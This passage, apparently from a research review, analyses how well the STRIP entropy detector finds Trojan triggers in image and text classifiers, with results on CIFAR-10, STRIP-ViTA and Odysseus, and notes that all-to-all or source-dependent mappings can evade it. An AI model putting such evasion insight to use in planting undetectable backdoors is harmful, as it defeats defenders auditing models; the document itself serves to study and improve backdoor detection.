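In the last row, the trigger changes both labels but leaves the prediction just as uncertain. Entropy depends on the probabilities and not on the class names, so STRIP could not detect an ideal all-to-all Trojan with a different target for every class. If several sources share a target, their probabilities add up and the entropy falls, so mixed mappings should be harder to detect than all-to-one mappings but easier than all-to-all ones. A real network may not apply the mapping so exactly to blended pictures.

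The method caught nearly all triggered pictures when the Trojan was all-to-one. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures, it missed 1.85% of digits with a small square as the trigger, and it missed no triggered pictures in four other combinations of trigger and dataset. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean picture was 0.029, and the highest entropy of any triggered picture was below 0.00000001.

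### Several triggers, or several sources

Adding target classes doesn't make detection harder for STRIP if each target has its own trigger. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers with ten different targets in a CIFAR-10 network. While rejecting 0.5% of clean pictures, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the pictures carrying any given trigger. When all ten triggers shared one target, it made no errors. STRIP tests only whether a trigger forces one label on every picture, and each trigger still does so when the targets differ.

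STRIP-ViTA, the later version for text and audio by Gao and colleagues, gave similar results. For text, it replaces 70% of the words instead of blending. The researchers planted ten triggers in a network that sorts consumer complaints into ten categories. When all the triggers shared one target, STRIP-ViTA missed less than 2% of the texts with any trigger while rejecting 3% of clean texts. When each trigger had its own target, it missed less than 3% but had to reject 5% of clean texts. Both attacks lowered clean accuracy from 79% to about 64%, so a buyer might have turned these networks down even without a detector. The researchers did not test triggers whose effect depends on the source class, and they call such attacks an open challenge.

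The original STRIP paper tests a single trigger that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" with a success rate of 98.2%, but affected only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures visibly differed, yet Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against this attack unless the defender has triggered examples. That is puzzling, because their usual threshold needs only clean pictures. They don't report how many triggered pictures that threshold would have missed.

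This attack has been compared to an all-to-all one, but it should be much easier for STRIP to detect. All seven source classes have the same target, so if a triggered dog is blended with a cat, the network can treat the result as either animal and still predict "horse". With a cyclic Trojan, the dog and the cat would have different targets. If the blending pictures come equally from all ten classes, 80% of them show a source class or a horse.

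### Random positions or the mapping?

STRIP did much worse on Odysseus, which contains many-to-one, many-to-many and mixed Trojans. Edraki and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.3% on its CIFAR-10 networks, with a precision of 0.958 and a recall of 0.36. STRIP therefore missed 64% of the Trojaned networks. About half the networks were clean, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those.

Edraki and colleagues blame the random trigger positions in Odysseus. They think a trigger overrides the rest of the picture only if it always appears in the same place. This is not obvious, because STRIP keeps the trigger in the same position in every copy of a picture, so an all-to-one network that has learned to recognise the trigger anywhere should keep returning the target. Random positions could still matter indirectly, if such a network more easily fails to recognise the trigger when another picture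 covers it.

The mapping could explain the low recall at least as well. If the Trojaned networks were evenly divided among the three mappings, and STRIP found every many-to-one Trojan and no others, its recall would be 0.33. That is close to the actual 0.36, but Edraki and colleagues don't give STRIP's results by mapping, so the match may be a coincidence.

On the public Tiny ImageNet networks, which have only one-to-one mappings, STRIP's accuracy was even lower, at 48.2%, so it can fail without many-to-many Trojans. The mapping could still be a cause, because a one-to-one trigger should also work only when the network recognises the source class. To separate the effect of the mapping from that of trigger position, one could train many-to-one and many-to-many networks with fixed and random trigger positions, and measure STRIP's recall for each of the four combinations.
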